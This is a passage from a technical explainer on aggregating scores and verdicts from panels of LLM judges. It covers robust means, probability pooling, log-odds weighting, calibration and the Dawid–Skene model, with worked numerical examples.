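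- When failures could be arbitrarily large numbers, the errors on HelpSteer 2 reached 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median with 40% of verdicts replaced.
- When failures were all zeros or the reverse of the true scores, the two methods differed by at most about 0.3.
- With no artificial failures, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and typically about 1% higher.

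The largest gains are the least relevant, because a simple range check would have removed the impossible scores and even an error of 9.2 is useless on a scale from 0 to 4. An ordinary median for each attribute worked as well as RoPoLL on everything except the random extremes. The real failures the researchers counted were unreadable replies, which averaged 0.6% on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3. An evaluator can identify these and treat them as missing. The case for RoPoLL therefore depends on failures that produce plausible scores, which the experiments only simulated.

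### Averaging distributions instead of scores

A language model that scores an answer from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each of the five scores before it outputs one. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can use the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If the probability is split about evenly between 4 and 5, the expected score is about 4.5.

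The evaluator can also combine the judges' full distributions. Linear pooling does this by averaging the probabilities that the judges give to each score. With fixed weights, the expected score of the pooled distribution equals the average of the judges' expected scores, so pooling only helps if the evaluator also uses the shape of the distribution.

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the K judges' probabilities for each score, takes the Kth root and rescales the results to add up to 1. This favors scores that every judge finds plausible, but it lets any one judge nearly veto a score. Suppose two judges each assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the scores 1, 2 and 3, and a third assigns 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01. Linear pooling makes 3 the most likely score, at 47%. Logarithmic pooling makes it 2, at 44%, because the third judge considers 3 so unlikely.

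*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines six small judges, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using a version of logarithmic pooling. For each item, a small neural network trained on human scores sets each judge's weight based on the shape of the judges' distributions. The final score is the expected score under the pooled distribution.

Across ten combinations of dataset and scale, JudgeMoE had an average rank correlation of 0.383 with human scores, compared with 0.304 for logarithmic pooling with equal weights. The best single judges in each combination averaged 0.341, but JudgeMoE's lead over them could have been due to chance. After the researchers added six more combinations, JudgeMoE led the best single judge by 0.039 on average and was ahead in 12 of the 16. Its lead over a pool with fixed weights, chosen to reduce the influence of judges with large or similar errors,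 was only 0.025 and still not statistically significant.

Much of the benefit seems to come from expected scores, which are far simpler to use. In a separate test of which inputs the network needs, using only each judge's most probable score gave a correlation of 0.263. Adding the expected score raised it to 0.367, and adding summaries of the distribution's shape as well raised it only to 0.378.

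One weak judge can also greatly reduce a combined score's correlation with human scores. On translations scored from 1 to 5, logarithmic pooling with equal weights had a correlation of 0.002, compared with 0.141 for the best judge alone. JudgeMoE's correlation was only 0.038, even though it gave the weakest judge almost no weight. Retraining it on the two best judges raised the correlation to 0.165. A larger judge can make combining scores unnecessary. DeepSeek-V3.2 alone beat the panel of six in three of four comparisons, with an average correlation of 0.571 against 0.497.

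### Unequal steps

An average treats the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, but a judge may not use the scale that way. Suppose two judges give one answer 4 and 9, and another 6 and 6. The first answer has the higher mean, 6.5 to 6. But if steps near the top of the scale represent smaller differences in quality, so that a 9 is worth only 7.5, the first answer's mean drops to 5.75 and the second answer ranks higher.

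Educational researchers have long dealt with this problem in human grading. The many-facet Rasch model estimates the size of each step from the data. The version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) is

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c)

where P(c) is the probability of score c, θ is the quality of the item, ρ is the severity of the judge and δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the attribute in question. The threshold τ(c) says how hard it is to get from score c to the next one, and the thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. If the data fit the model badly, *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating this as evidence of a problem with the judges or the questions instead of adjusting the model until it fits.

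In that version, all judges have the same thresholds. Ahn's method, AGORA, estimates separate ones for each judge, so an 8 from a judge that rarely scores above 7 can count for more than an 8 from a generous judge. It needs no human labels. On the three datasets in the table above, its rank correlations were 0.556, 0.705 and 0.426, each slightly higher than the trimmed mean's. But AGORA also gives more weight to judges whose scores closely track the estimated quality, so we can't tell from these results how much the separate thresholds contribute.

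Choosing a different scale doesn't avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each gave the best agreement with humans for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

### Split panels

A mean can also represent an opinion that no judge holds. Scores of 9, 9, 9, 1 and 1 average 5.8, and so do 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. In the first panel, three judges rate the answer excellent and two rate it terrible, perhaps because those two detected a factual error or because the instructions didn't specify whether style or accuracy matters more. In the second, all five rate it mediocre. Using the median doesn't solve this, since the first panel's median is 9, which hides the two low scores.

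An average can also hide uncertainty within a single judge. Liu and colleagues point out that a judge that gives scores of 1 and 3 a probability of one half each has the same expected score as a judge that is certain of a 2. Evaluators should therefore store the individual scores and report their spread along with the average. They can then send the items with the widest spread to a human, who can check whether the low scores reflect a real error.

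## Weighting judges by accuracy on a labelled sample

An evaluator who has reference labels for some items can count how often each judge is right and give more weight to the more accurate ones. If the judges' errors are conditionally independent, the best weights follow from Bayes' rule.

### From accuracy to weight

Suppose a judge has the same accuracy p on correct and incorrect answers. It returns "yes" for a correct answer with probability p and for an incorrect one with probability 1 − p. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. Under conditional independence, the factors from different judges multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

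ln(odds after the votes) = ln(odds before the votes) + Σ ± ln(p / (1 − p))

A judge with accuracy p gets a log-odds weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at an accuracy of 0.5, 0.85 at 0.7, 2.20 at 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99. The rule adds this weight for a "yes" and subtracts it for a "no". If both classes are equally common, the class with the larger total weight is more probable, so no other rule using the same verdicts can be right more often.

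Nitzan and Paroush published this result for voters of unequal ability in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984) derived the same rule. In machine learning, the rule is called naive Bayes. Berend and Kontorovich, in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), point out that independence is the only truly restrictive assumption, because it is easy to estimate how common each class is and adjust for it.

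### An example with five judges

Five judges with known accuracies grade one answer:

| Judge | Accuracy | Verdict | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | 2.197 |
| B | 0.8 | yes | 1.386 |
| C | 0.8 | no | 1.386 |
| D | 0.7 | no | 0.847 |
| E | 0.7 | no | 0.847 |

"Yes" wins by 3.58 to 3.08. The difference of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1.65 to 1, so with equal priors "yes" is correct with probability 0.62. A majority vote gives "no", and so do weights proportional to accuracy, by 2.2 to 1.7.

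Log-odds voting with this panel is right 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a majority vote and 90% for Judge A alone. The gain over majority voting is small because the two rules give different verdicts on only about 4% of items. Weights matter more when the judges differ more in accuracy. In the earlier example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the best judge's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two weights combined (0.81). The weighted vote therefore always follows the best judge and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

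*Beyond Majority Voting* proves that the weighted vote is more accurate than the best judge whenever that judge's weight is smaller than the sum of the others' weights. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) works out when the best rule is a simple majority, a weighted majority or a single expert's verdict. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* covers the case where the best rule is a simple majority among the most accurate judges. For example, if three judges have an accuracy of 0.9 and two have 0.6, the two weaker judges can never change the weighted result, so it always matches the majority of the other three. The weighted vote is right 97.2% of the time, compared with 94.3% for a simple majority of all five.

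### Why accuracy is a poor weight

Weights proportional to accuracy behave almost like equal weights. Judges that are better than chance have accuracies between 0.5 and 1, so none can have more than twice the weight of another. In the five-judge panel above, any three judges outweigh the other two, so the weighted verdict always matches the majority's. The same is true of any three-judge panel whose members are all better than chance. A judge that flips a coin would get a weight of 0.5, more than half of Judge A's, although its votes contain no information.

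The difference also shows up with real judges. Li measured the judges' accuracies on half of each benchmark and tested the rules on the other half. With 38 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard comparisons, a majority vote was right on 70.4% of items, accuracy-proportional weights on 70.7% and log-odds weights on 73.9%. With 104 judges on RewardBench, the figures were 90.2%, 91.0% and 93.6%.

Subtracting one half from each accuracy gives much better weights. A coin-flipping judge then gets zero weight, and the weights are nearly proportional to the log-odds when accuracies are close to 0.5. They still undervalue excellent judges. Increasing a judge's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 raises this weight only from 0.40 to 0.49, but more than doubles the log-odds weight. In the five-judge example, the subtraction produces a tie at 0.7 each. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, when the accuracies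 are known, using these simpler weights never lowers accuracy by more than one sixteenth, or about six percentage points.

### More than two classes

With M classes, suppose that a judge that errs is equally likely to choose any of the M − 1 wrong ones. It then picks each wrong class with probability (1 − p)/(M − 1), and the weight of its vote becomes

ln((M − 1)p / (1 − p))

The combined verdict is the class with the largest total weight. A judge's weight is zero when its accuracy is 1/M, the accuracy of random guessing among M classes. A judge that is right half the time has a weight of 1.10 with four classes and zero with two.

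The formula adds ln(M − 1) to every judge's two-class weight, which makes the weights more equal. It takes six judges with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote one with 0.9 when there are two classes, but only three, if they agree, when there are four. This is because independent judges rarely all choose the same wrong class.

Real judges may often choose the same wrong option, because one wrong option is usually more tempting than the others. Shuffling the options, as *Beyond Majority Voting* recommends, spreads each judge's errors evenly over the labels A, B, C and D. But if every judge sees the same shuffled order, those that choose the tempting option still vote for the same label, and the formula gives their agreement too much weight.

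### Lenient and strict judges

A single weight treats a pass and a fail as equally informative, which is wrong for a biased judge. The solution is to estimate the judge's error rates separately for correct and incorrect answers:

weight of a pass = ln(P(pass | correct) / P(pass | incorrect))

weight of a fail = ln(P(fail | correct) / P(fail | incorrect))

Suppose a lenient judge passes 95% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. A pass adds ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46 to the log-odds that the answer is correct, and a fail adds ln(0.05/0.40) = −2.08. A pass is weak evidence because the judge passes most answers anyway, but a fail is strong evidence that the answer is incorrect.

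If half of the answers are correct, this judge's accuracy is 67.5%, and the single-weight formula gives +0.73 for a pass and −0.73 for a fail. Using a single weight can produce the wrong result. Suppose two such judges pass an answer and a third, which is right 75% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, fails it. The answer passes with single weights, because the total is 0.73 + 0.73 − 1.10 = 0.36, but fails with separate weights, because the total is 0.46 + 0.46 − 1.10 = −0.18.

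With separate weights, the evaluator can also use refusals as evidence. If a judge refuses to grade incorrect answers more often than correct ones, a refusal is weak evidence that the answer is incorrect, and the same formula gives its weight. If refusals are unrelated to correctness, their weight is zero, and the evaluator can leave the judge out of the sum for any item it refuses to grade.

### How common each class is

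The formula starts from the log odds that an answer is correct before any votes are counted. In the five-judge example, the votes add 0.50 in favour of "yes". If only 30% of answers are correct, the starting value is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, which brings the total to −0.35. The probability that the answer is correct is then 0.41, so the combined verdict changes to "no".

Class frequencies also affect the measured accuracy of a biased judge. The lenient judge above has an accuracy of 89.5% if 90% of the answers are correct, but 45.5% if 10% are. A judge that passes everything is 90% accurate on a sample in which 90% of the answers are correct. The single-weight formula would give it a weight of 2.20, although its verdicts don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. With separate weights, its pass verdict gets a weight of ln(1/1) = 0.

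This is a good reason to use separate weights when one class is much more common than the other. Separate weights also make it easier to apply the panel to a new batch with a different mix of answers. As long as the judges' error rates within each class stay the same, the evaluator only has to change the starting odds.

### Weights from small samples

The formulas so far require the judges' true error rates, but a labelled sample provides only estimates. If a judge gets all 10 labelled items right, its estimated accuracy is 1 and its weight is infinite, so it outvotes the rest of the panel on every item.

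A simple remedy is to add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each judge's record. For a judge with k right verdicts out of m, the weight becomes

ln((k + 1) / (m − k + 1))

A judge with 9 right out of 10 now gets a weight of 1.61 instead of 2.20. With 90 right out of 100, it gets 2.11, because the adjustment matters less as the sample grows. A perfect record on 10 items gives 2.40.

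Berend and Kontorovich show that these weights are optimal if, before seeing any labels, the evaluator considers every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely. This assumption is too pessimistic for most judges. Their more general formula, ln((k + α)/(m − k + β)), allows any number of imaginary right verdicts (α) and wrong verdicts (β). If judges for this kind of task are usually right about 70% of the time, α = 7 and β = 3 would be a reasonable choice. A judge with 9 right out of 10 would then get a weight of 1.39, and a judge with no labelled items would get 0.85 instead of zero. When there are no labels, every judge has the same weight and the rule becomes a majority vote.

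Berend and Kontorovich tested the methods in simulations of five voters. When the accuracies could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the log-odds weights that added two imaginary verdicts per voter, one correct and one incorrect, did best at every sample size. Unadjusted log-odds weights needed about 60 labelled items per voter to outperform the cruder method of weighting each voter by its estimated accuracy minus one half. For a panel chosen to make the difference between these two methods as large as possible, about 13 items were enough.

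Even a moderate sample leaves a judge's weight quite uncertain. The standard error of an unadjusted weight is approximately 1/√(mp(1 − p)). For a judge with a true accuracy of 0.8 and 50 labelled items, this is 0.35, so an estimate one standard error too low or too high would be 1.03 or 1.74, the correct weights for accuracies of 0.74 and 0.85. Such errors change the verdict only when the votes are close, but those are also the items where weighting can improve on a majority vote. If the judges seem about equally good and there are only a few dozen labels, a majority vote may do just as well.

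Separate weights for passes and fails need more labels because some verdicts are rare. The lenient judge fails only 5% of correct answers, so in a sample of 20 correct answers it might fail none. The unadjusted weight of a fail would then be minus infinity, and a fail from this judge would reject any answer regardless of the other judges' verdicts. If it also fails 8 of 20 incorrect answers, adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each class gives a fail a weight of ln((1/22)/(9/22)) = −2.20.

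### Logistic regression on the verdicts

Log-odds voting estimates each judge's weight separately. Logistic regression instead finds the set of weights that together best predict the reference labels. This is a simple form of stacking, in which one model learns how to combine the outputs of others. If each verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the model is

ln(odds that the answer is correct) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K

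If the judges' errors are conditionally independent and there are enough labels, logistic regression produces the same probabilities as log-odds voting with separate weights. Each judge's coefficient is its weight for a pass minus its weight for a fail, so the lenient judge's is 0.46 − (−2.08) = 2.54. The constant b is the log of the starting odds plus the judges' weights for a fail.

The two methods differ when judges tend to make the same errors. Suppose two judges always return the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, and an independent third judge is right 80% of the time. Log-odds voting counts the pair's verdict twice, giving it a weight of 1.69 against the third judge's 1.39, so it always follows the pair and is right only 70% of the time. Logistic regression gives the pair a combined weight of 0.85, the same as one of them would get alone, so it follows the third judge.

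Logistic regression has to estimate how the judges' verdicts vary together, which takes more labels than log-odds voting. With few labels per judge, some combination of weights may fit every label in the sample perfectly. The weights then grow without limit, much as a judge with a perfect record gets infinite weight in log-odds voting. A penalty on large weights prevents this. Logistic regression also needs a verdict from every judge on every item, or a way to fill in missing verdicts, whereas log-odds voting can leave out a missing judge.

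For a panel of five judges and a few hundred labels, logistic regression with a penalty is worth trying. With dozens of judges and the same number of labels, log-odds weights are the safer starting point. Testing both on held-out items can show which works better.

### Calibrating the combined probability

The sum of the log-odds weights also gives a probability, but it is too extreme if the judges share errors, because the formula counts the same evidence several times. On JudgeBench, Li's weighted panel gave its verdict a probability of at least 90% on 87% of items, but only 77.7% of those verdicts were right. The panel's log-loss was 1.22, compared with 0.69 for a panel that gives every item a probability of one half.

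The evaluator can correct the probabilities by using labelled items to learn how often the panel is right at each level of confidence. These should be different items from the ones used to set the weights, since the panel will look more reliable than it is on those. Common methods differ in how much they can change:

- Temperature scaling multiplies the total log-odds by one number. If that number is 0.4, a total of 4.60 becomes 1.84, which lowers the probability from 99% to 86%. The verdicts stay the same.
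- Platt scaling also adds a constant, which can correct a panel that leans towards passing or failing answers.
- Beta calibration uses three numbers and can adjust high and low probabilities differently.
- Isotonic regression fits any rising step function, so it needs the most labels.

In Li's tests, temperature scaling reduced the full panel's log-loss from 1.22 to 0.55 on JudgeBench and from 0.41 to 0.23 on RewardBench.

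### Keeping or dropping weak judges

If the evaluator knows the judges' error rates and the judges err independently, dropping a judge never makes the weighted vote more accurate, because a judge with accuracy near ½ already has a weight close to zero. Berend and Kontorovich show that the weighted vote's chance of error falls roughly exponentially as the sum of (p − ½) × ln(p/(1 − p)) over the judges grows, where p is a judge's accuracy. A judge with an accuracy of 0.9 adds about as much to this sum as five judges with 0.7 or 22 with 0.6.

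Li points out that a judge that picks the right one of two options 30% of the time is as informative as one that does so 70% of the time. The 30% judge gets a weight of −0.85, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no". A judge is useless only if it is equally likely to return "yes" for correct and incorrect answers.

Reversing a judge's verdicts is only safe if the judge will stay worse than chance. LLMBar, another of Li's benchmarks, includes comparisons designed to mislead judges, and two judges in its panel were right only 41% and 45% of the time. Reversing their verdicts could make them wrong on ordinary items. An accuracy below one half may also mean that the program reads the verdicts the wrong way round. Despite the theory, Li advises removing judges whose accuracy is more than two standard errors below one half.

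In Li's simulation of 30 independent judges with an average accuracy of 0.7, dropping judges lowered accuracy when they were all about equally good. Log-odds voting with all 30 was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the best half or third, whichever did better.

On real benchmarks, dropping weak judges improved accuracy. With log-odds weights, the top three judges were right on 80.3% of JudgeBench items, compared with 73.9% for all 38. On RewardBench, the figures were 95.7% and 93.6%. Shared errors are a likely reason. Thirty judges with an accuracy of 0.6 have a total weight of 12.2, enough to outvote five judges with an accuracy of 0.9, whose total is 11.0. The thirty should outvote the five if they err independently, but not if they all make the same mistakes.

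### Does calibration favour the full panel?

Li's main claim is that calibration reverses this result. On JudgeBench, the full panel's log-loss after beta calibration was 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the top five judges.

These losses are suspiciously low. A log-loss of 0.016 means that the panel typically gave the right verdict a probability of about 98%, on a benchmark where the majority was wrong on 30% of items. This is probably because almost all the labels were in one class. If the data record 1 whenever a judge chose the better response, the correct label is 1 for every item. Calibration can then score almost perfectly by learning to always predict 1, which would be useless for a new comparison where nobody knows which response is better.

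The paper doesn't state what its labels of 0 and 1 stand for or how many items are in each class. But several of its results are hard to explain if the classes were balanced:

- Beta calibration raised the accuracy of a plain vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. The calibration used only the share of votes for each option, so it had to treat all items with the same share alike. With balanced classes, that could hardly correct every one of the majority's mistakes.
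- On RewardBench 2, temperature scaling left the accuracy at 84.2%, while Platt scaling raised it to 98.8% and beta calibration to 100%. Temperature scaling is the only one of the three that can't learn to favour one class.
- Logistic regression on the verdicts had a log-loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks. Li attributes this to memorising the calibration items, but memorising them wouldn't produce such a low loss on the separate test items. Because Li capped probabilities at 0.999, 0.001 is also the lowest possible loss, and always predicting 1 would achieve it if every label were 1.

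Li tested the methods on items that weren't used for fitting, so ordinary overfitting is not a good explanation for the low loss. Li also replaced the labels with random ones, and the loss rose to about 0.70–0.75, as it should when there is nothing to learn. However, random labels are balanced even if the real ones are not, so this check can't rule out class imbalance as the cause. A better check would be to compare the loss with the log-loss of a constant prediction equal to the share of 1s among the calibration labels, which would be about 0.69 with balanced classes and close to zero if nearly all the labels were 1.

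The results without calibration and those with temperature scaling don't have this problem, because both approaches treat the two classes symmetrically. These results give little support for keeping every judge. Without any calibration, the top three judges had a log-loss of 0.50 on JudgeBench and 0.20 on RewardBench, slightly better than the full panel's 0.55 and 0.23 after temperature scaling. The comparison on RewardBench 2 is unclear, because the top three had a loss of 0.52 and the paper gives both 0.36 and 0.52 for the full panel after temperature scaling.

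## Estimating error rates without labels: the Dawid–Skene model

An evaluator with no reference labels can estimate each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree, provided their errors are independent given the true label.

### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose two judges grade answers as correct or incorrect, and each is as accurate on correct answers as on incorrect ones. Their accuracies are p₁ and p₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Rearranging this gives

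(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) = 2a₁₂ − 1

For a judge with accuracy p, 2p − 1 is 0 if the judge guesses and 1 if it is always right. Two judges aren't enough, because their agreement rate gives one equation with two unknown accuracies. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but it also fits two judges at about 0.85. A third judge adds one unknown and two equations, for three of each.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand sides of the three equations are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1's accuracy:

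(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and judge 1's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 for judge 2 and 0.7 for judge 3. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses this formula in weak supervision, where developers train models on labels from several unreliable sources.

The square root could also be −0.8. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates, so the evaluator has to assume the judges are mostly better than chance.

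Small errors in the agreement rates can become large errors in the accuracies. With 100 items, an agreement rate of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.05. If judges 2 and 3 happened to agree on 57% of the items instead of 62%, judge 1's estimated accuracy would be 1.02, which is impossible. The errors are larger when judges are weak, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. *Fast and Three-rious* proves an error bound that becomes 32 times as large when the smallest value of 2p − 1 is halved.

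### The full model

The formula also fails for lenient judges. Two judges that pass every answer always agree, so they would look perfect. The Dawid–Skene model solves this by estimating a full confusion matrix for each judge. It has two sets of parameters:

- πₘ is the share of items whose true class is m.
- Eⱼ(m, v) is the probability that judge j returns verdict v when the true class is m.

The model assumes conditional independence, so for an item of class m, the probability of the panel's verdicts is the product of the judges' separate probabilities. Nobody observes the true class, so the model adds up this product over all the classes, weighted by how common each one is. Multiplying the results for all items gives the likelihood:

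L = Πᵢ Σₘ πₘ Πⱼ Eⱼ(m, vᵢⱼ)

Here vᵢⱼ is judge j's verdict on item i. The user's guide to Stan, a programming language for statistical models, explains that the product leaves out missing verdicts.

The verdicts can determine the model's parameters only if there are enough judges. With two classes, three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. The model also has seven unknowns, which are the frequency of one class and two error rates for each of the three judges. Two judges are too few because they give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

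The model can tell skill from leniency because it doesn't use the raw agreement rate. If two judges passed answers independently of each other, the share of answers that both pass would be the product of their pass rates. The actual share exceeds this by

π(1 − π) × d₁ × d₂

where π is the share of correct answers and d is a judge's pass rate on correct answers minus its pass rate on incorrect ones. For two judges that pass everything, both values of d are zero and so is the excess.

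When the evaluator already knows the class frequencies, the agreement between pairs of judges is enough to estimate their error rates. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) solves a quadratic equation to get the separate error rates of three judges. Halving its guaranteed error bound takes 16 times as many items.

For more than two classes, *Spectral Methods Meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) divides the judges into three groups and recovers the class frequencies and each group's average confusion matrix from how often each combination of the groups' verdicts occurs. This requires every class to produce its own pattern of verdicts. If no judge treats "good" answers differently from "very good" ones, no amount of data will show how common each is.

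### The algorithm step by step

If the evaluator knew the true classes, estimating the confusion matrices would only take counting. If the evaluator knew the matrices, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each class for each item. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between these two calculations:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as its provisional class.
2. Estimate each class's frequency, and count how often each judge returns each verdict on items of each class.
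3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability of each class for every item. For class m, multiply πₘ by the judges' values of Eⱼ(m, v), then divide by the total over all classes.
4. Return to step 2, but count each item fractionally. An item that is correct with probability 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a correct answer and 0.3 of an incorrect one.
5. Stop when the estimates no longer change.

Step 3 is log-odds voting with separate weights for passes and fails, using estimated error rates instead of measured ones. The likelihood never decreases from one round to the next.

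The table below continues the example of three judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The judges grade 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and each pattern of verdicts occurs as often as the model predicts. The table lists the 500 answers that most judges passed. The other 500 have the opposite verdicts in the same numbers.

| Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Answers | P(correct), first round | P(correct), final |
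|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | 255 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| pass | pass | fail | 115 | 0.932 | 0.939 |
| pass | fail | pass | 75 | 0.827 | 0.840 |
| fail | pass | pass | 55 | 0.701 | 0.509 |

The algorithm starts by treating all 500 items as correct. Judge 1 passes 255 + 115 + 75 = 445 of them, so its first estimated accuracy is 0.89. The estimates for judges 2 and 3 are 0.85 and 0.77, both too high because each judge's own verdict counts toward the majority it is compared with.

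The algorithm then completes the first round by calculating the class probabilities. In the last row, judge 1's fail divides the odds that the answer is correct by 0.89/0.11 = 8.09, while the two passes multiply them by 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 and 0.77/0.23 = 3.35. The resulting odds are 2.34, or a probability of 0.701.

In the second round, each of these 55 answers counts as 0.701 correct, and each of the 55 with the opposite verdicts counts as 0.299 correct. The new accuracy estimates are 0.878, 0.824 and 0.724. Three rounds later they are 0.884, 0.812 and 0.704, and they keep moving slowly towards 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm slow but sure in the abstract of *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979).

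The final verdicts in this example are the same as the majority's, but the confidence in them changes. When judge 1 disagrees with both of the others, the two possible answers are about equally likely, so an evaluator who sends doubtful items to a human should start with those 110.

### The anaesthetists

Dawid and Skene developed the model for medical records, where doctors often disagree and nobody knows the true answer. In their example, five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's fitness for surgery from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, so there were 315 ratings.

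*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) fits a Bayesian version of the model to these data. It estimates that about 38% of the patients belong in class 1, 41% in class 2, 14% in class 3 and 8% in class 4. The first anaesthetist rates a class 1 patient correctly about 86% of the time, and most of the anaesthetists' errors are off by a single grade. The class remains seriously in doubt for only five patients.

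Dawid and Skene's original results were more certain than the data justified. Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, point to patient 36, who received four ratings of 3 and three of 4. Dawid and Skene gave this patient a 100% probability of being in class 4. But class 4 was the rarest, and the anaesthetists agreed unanimously on only one patient in it. With so few examples, a patient's own ratings can largely determine the error rates that the model then uses to classify that patient. Pullin and colleagues' version puts patient 36 in class 3, though not with certainty.

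Patient 3 received three ratings of 1 and four of 2. The 1979 estimate was again 100%, this time for class 2, compared with 60% from the Bayesian version and 50% from Zhao and colleagues' method. Zhao and colleagues blame the Dawid–Skene model's problems partly on the class frequencies, which they consider redundant and impossible to estimate. This conflicts with the result of Zhang and colleagues, who recover the frequencies together with the confusion matrices.

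In another of Pullin and colleagues' examples, the model detects bias without labels. Five dentists looked for tooth decay on X-rays, and in 789 cases only the fifth dentist reported any. The model estimates that the first four dentists are very accurate on healthy teeth but miss more of the decay, and that the fifth is much better at spotting decay than at recognising healthy teeth. A panel with one strict judge among several lenient ones would produce similar data.

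The model treats the first anaesthetist's three ratings of a patient as independent given the patient's true class. Repeated runs of one language model break this assumption, so the evaluator should again reduce them to a single verdict before fitting the model.

### What can go wrong

**Swapped classes.** Swapping class labels throughout the model doesn't change the likelihood. With two classes, there is always a second, equally likely solution in which "correct" means "incorrect" and every judge that looked better than chance looks worse than chance. With five classes, there are 120 equivalent solutions. A swap is easy to spot when most of the estimated confusion matrices have their largest values off the diagonal. Zhang and colleagues order the classes by assuming that each of their three groups of judges is more likely, on average, to return the right class than any particular wrong one,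 though individual judges can violate this assumption.

**A panel that is mostly worse than chance.** The swap is easy to miss here because the wrong solution gives most judges accuracies above 0.5. Suppose three judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 on a set of misleading items. The two weak judges agree with each other on 52% of items and with the strong judge on 42%. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 fit these figures equally well, and the algorithm settles on them if it starts from majority votes. It then returns the opposite of the best judge's verdict on every item and is right 10% of the time, whereas a plain majority vote would be right 59% of the time. The warning sign is an estimated accuracy of 0.1 for a model that does well elsewhere.

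Choosing between the two solutions requires evidence from outside the panel, but a few labelled items are usually enough. In the earlier example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the combined verdict is right 90% of the time under the true solution and 10% of the time under its mirror image. If the evaluator checks five labelled items and keeps the solution that matches most of them, it will be the right one 99% of the time. The evaluator can also include labelled items in the algorithm by fixing their class probabilities at 0 or 1 in every round, which also improves the estimated error rates.

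EM can stop at a local optimum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The usual remedy is to try several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Zhang and colleagues instead start from the rough estimates that their three groups provide. They prove that a single round of EM from there is close to the best any method can achieve, given enough judges and items. Zhao and colleagues note that starting every item with equal probabilities for all classes doesn't work. Each judge's error rates then come out the same for every class, and the next round reproduces the equal probabilities.

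The algorithm can estimate an error rate as exactly 0 or 1. For example, if a judge passes none of the answers that the algorithm currently considers incorrect, a pass from that judge gets infinite weight, as can happen in log-odds voting with a small labelled sample. Later rounds can't undo this, because the answers the judge passes never count as incorrect. The problem is most likely when a class is rare.

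The model's estimates are unreliable when there are too few items for the number of parameters. With M classes, each judge's confusion matrix has M(M − 1) free values. For five judges, the model has 11 parameters if there are two classes and 104 if the judges score from 1 to 5, counting class frequencies. The model fitted to the anaesthetists' data had 63 parameters for 45 patients. Zhao and colleagues simulated six raters, four classes and 100 items, using their modified version of the model. The typical error in an estimated accuracy was 0.07 to 0.11 when the raters were right about 80% of the time, and around 0.15 when they were right half the time. Errors that large make some judges' weights little more reliable than guesses.

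**Shared errors.** The model finds the classes that best explain the judges' agreement. If the judges all favour long answers, those classes may reflect answer length. Shared errors can mislead even when the judges' true accuracies are known. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives a three-judge example where a rule that uses the true accuracies but assumes independence gives the wrong class a probability of almost 1.

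### Priors

As in the previous section, a prior adds imaginary verdicts to each judge's record, which keeps the estimates away from 0 and 1. By default, Pullin and colleagues add about eight imaginary verdicts per class for each judge and assume that 60% are right. With two classes, that adds 4.8 right verdicts and 3.2 wrong ones for each class. The assumption is too optimistic when there are dozens of classes. An evaluator who knows that one judge is stronger than the others can give that judge its own prior.

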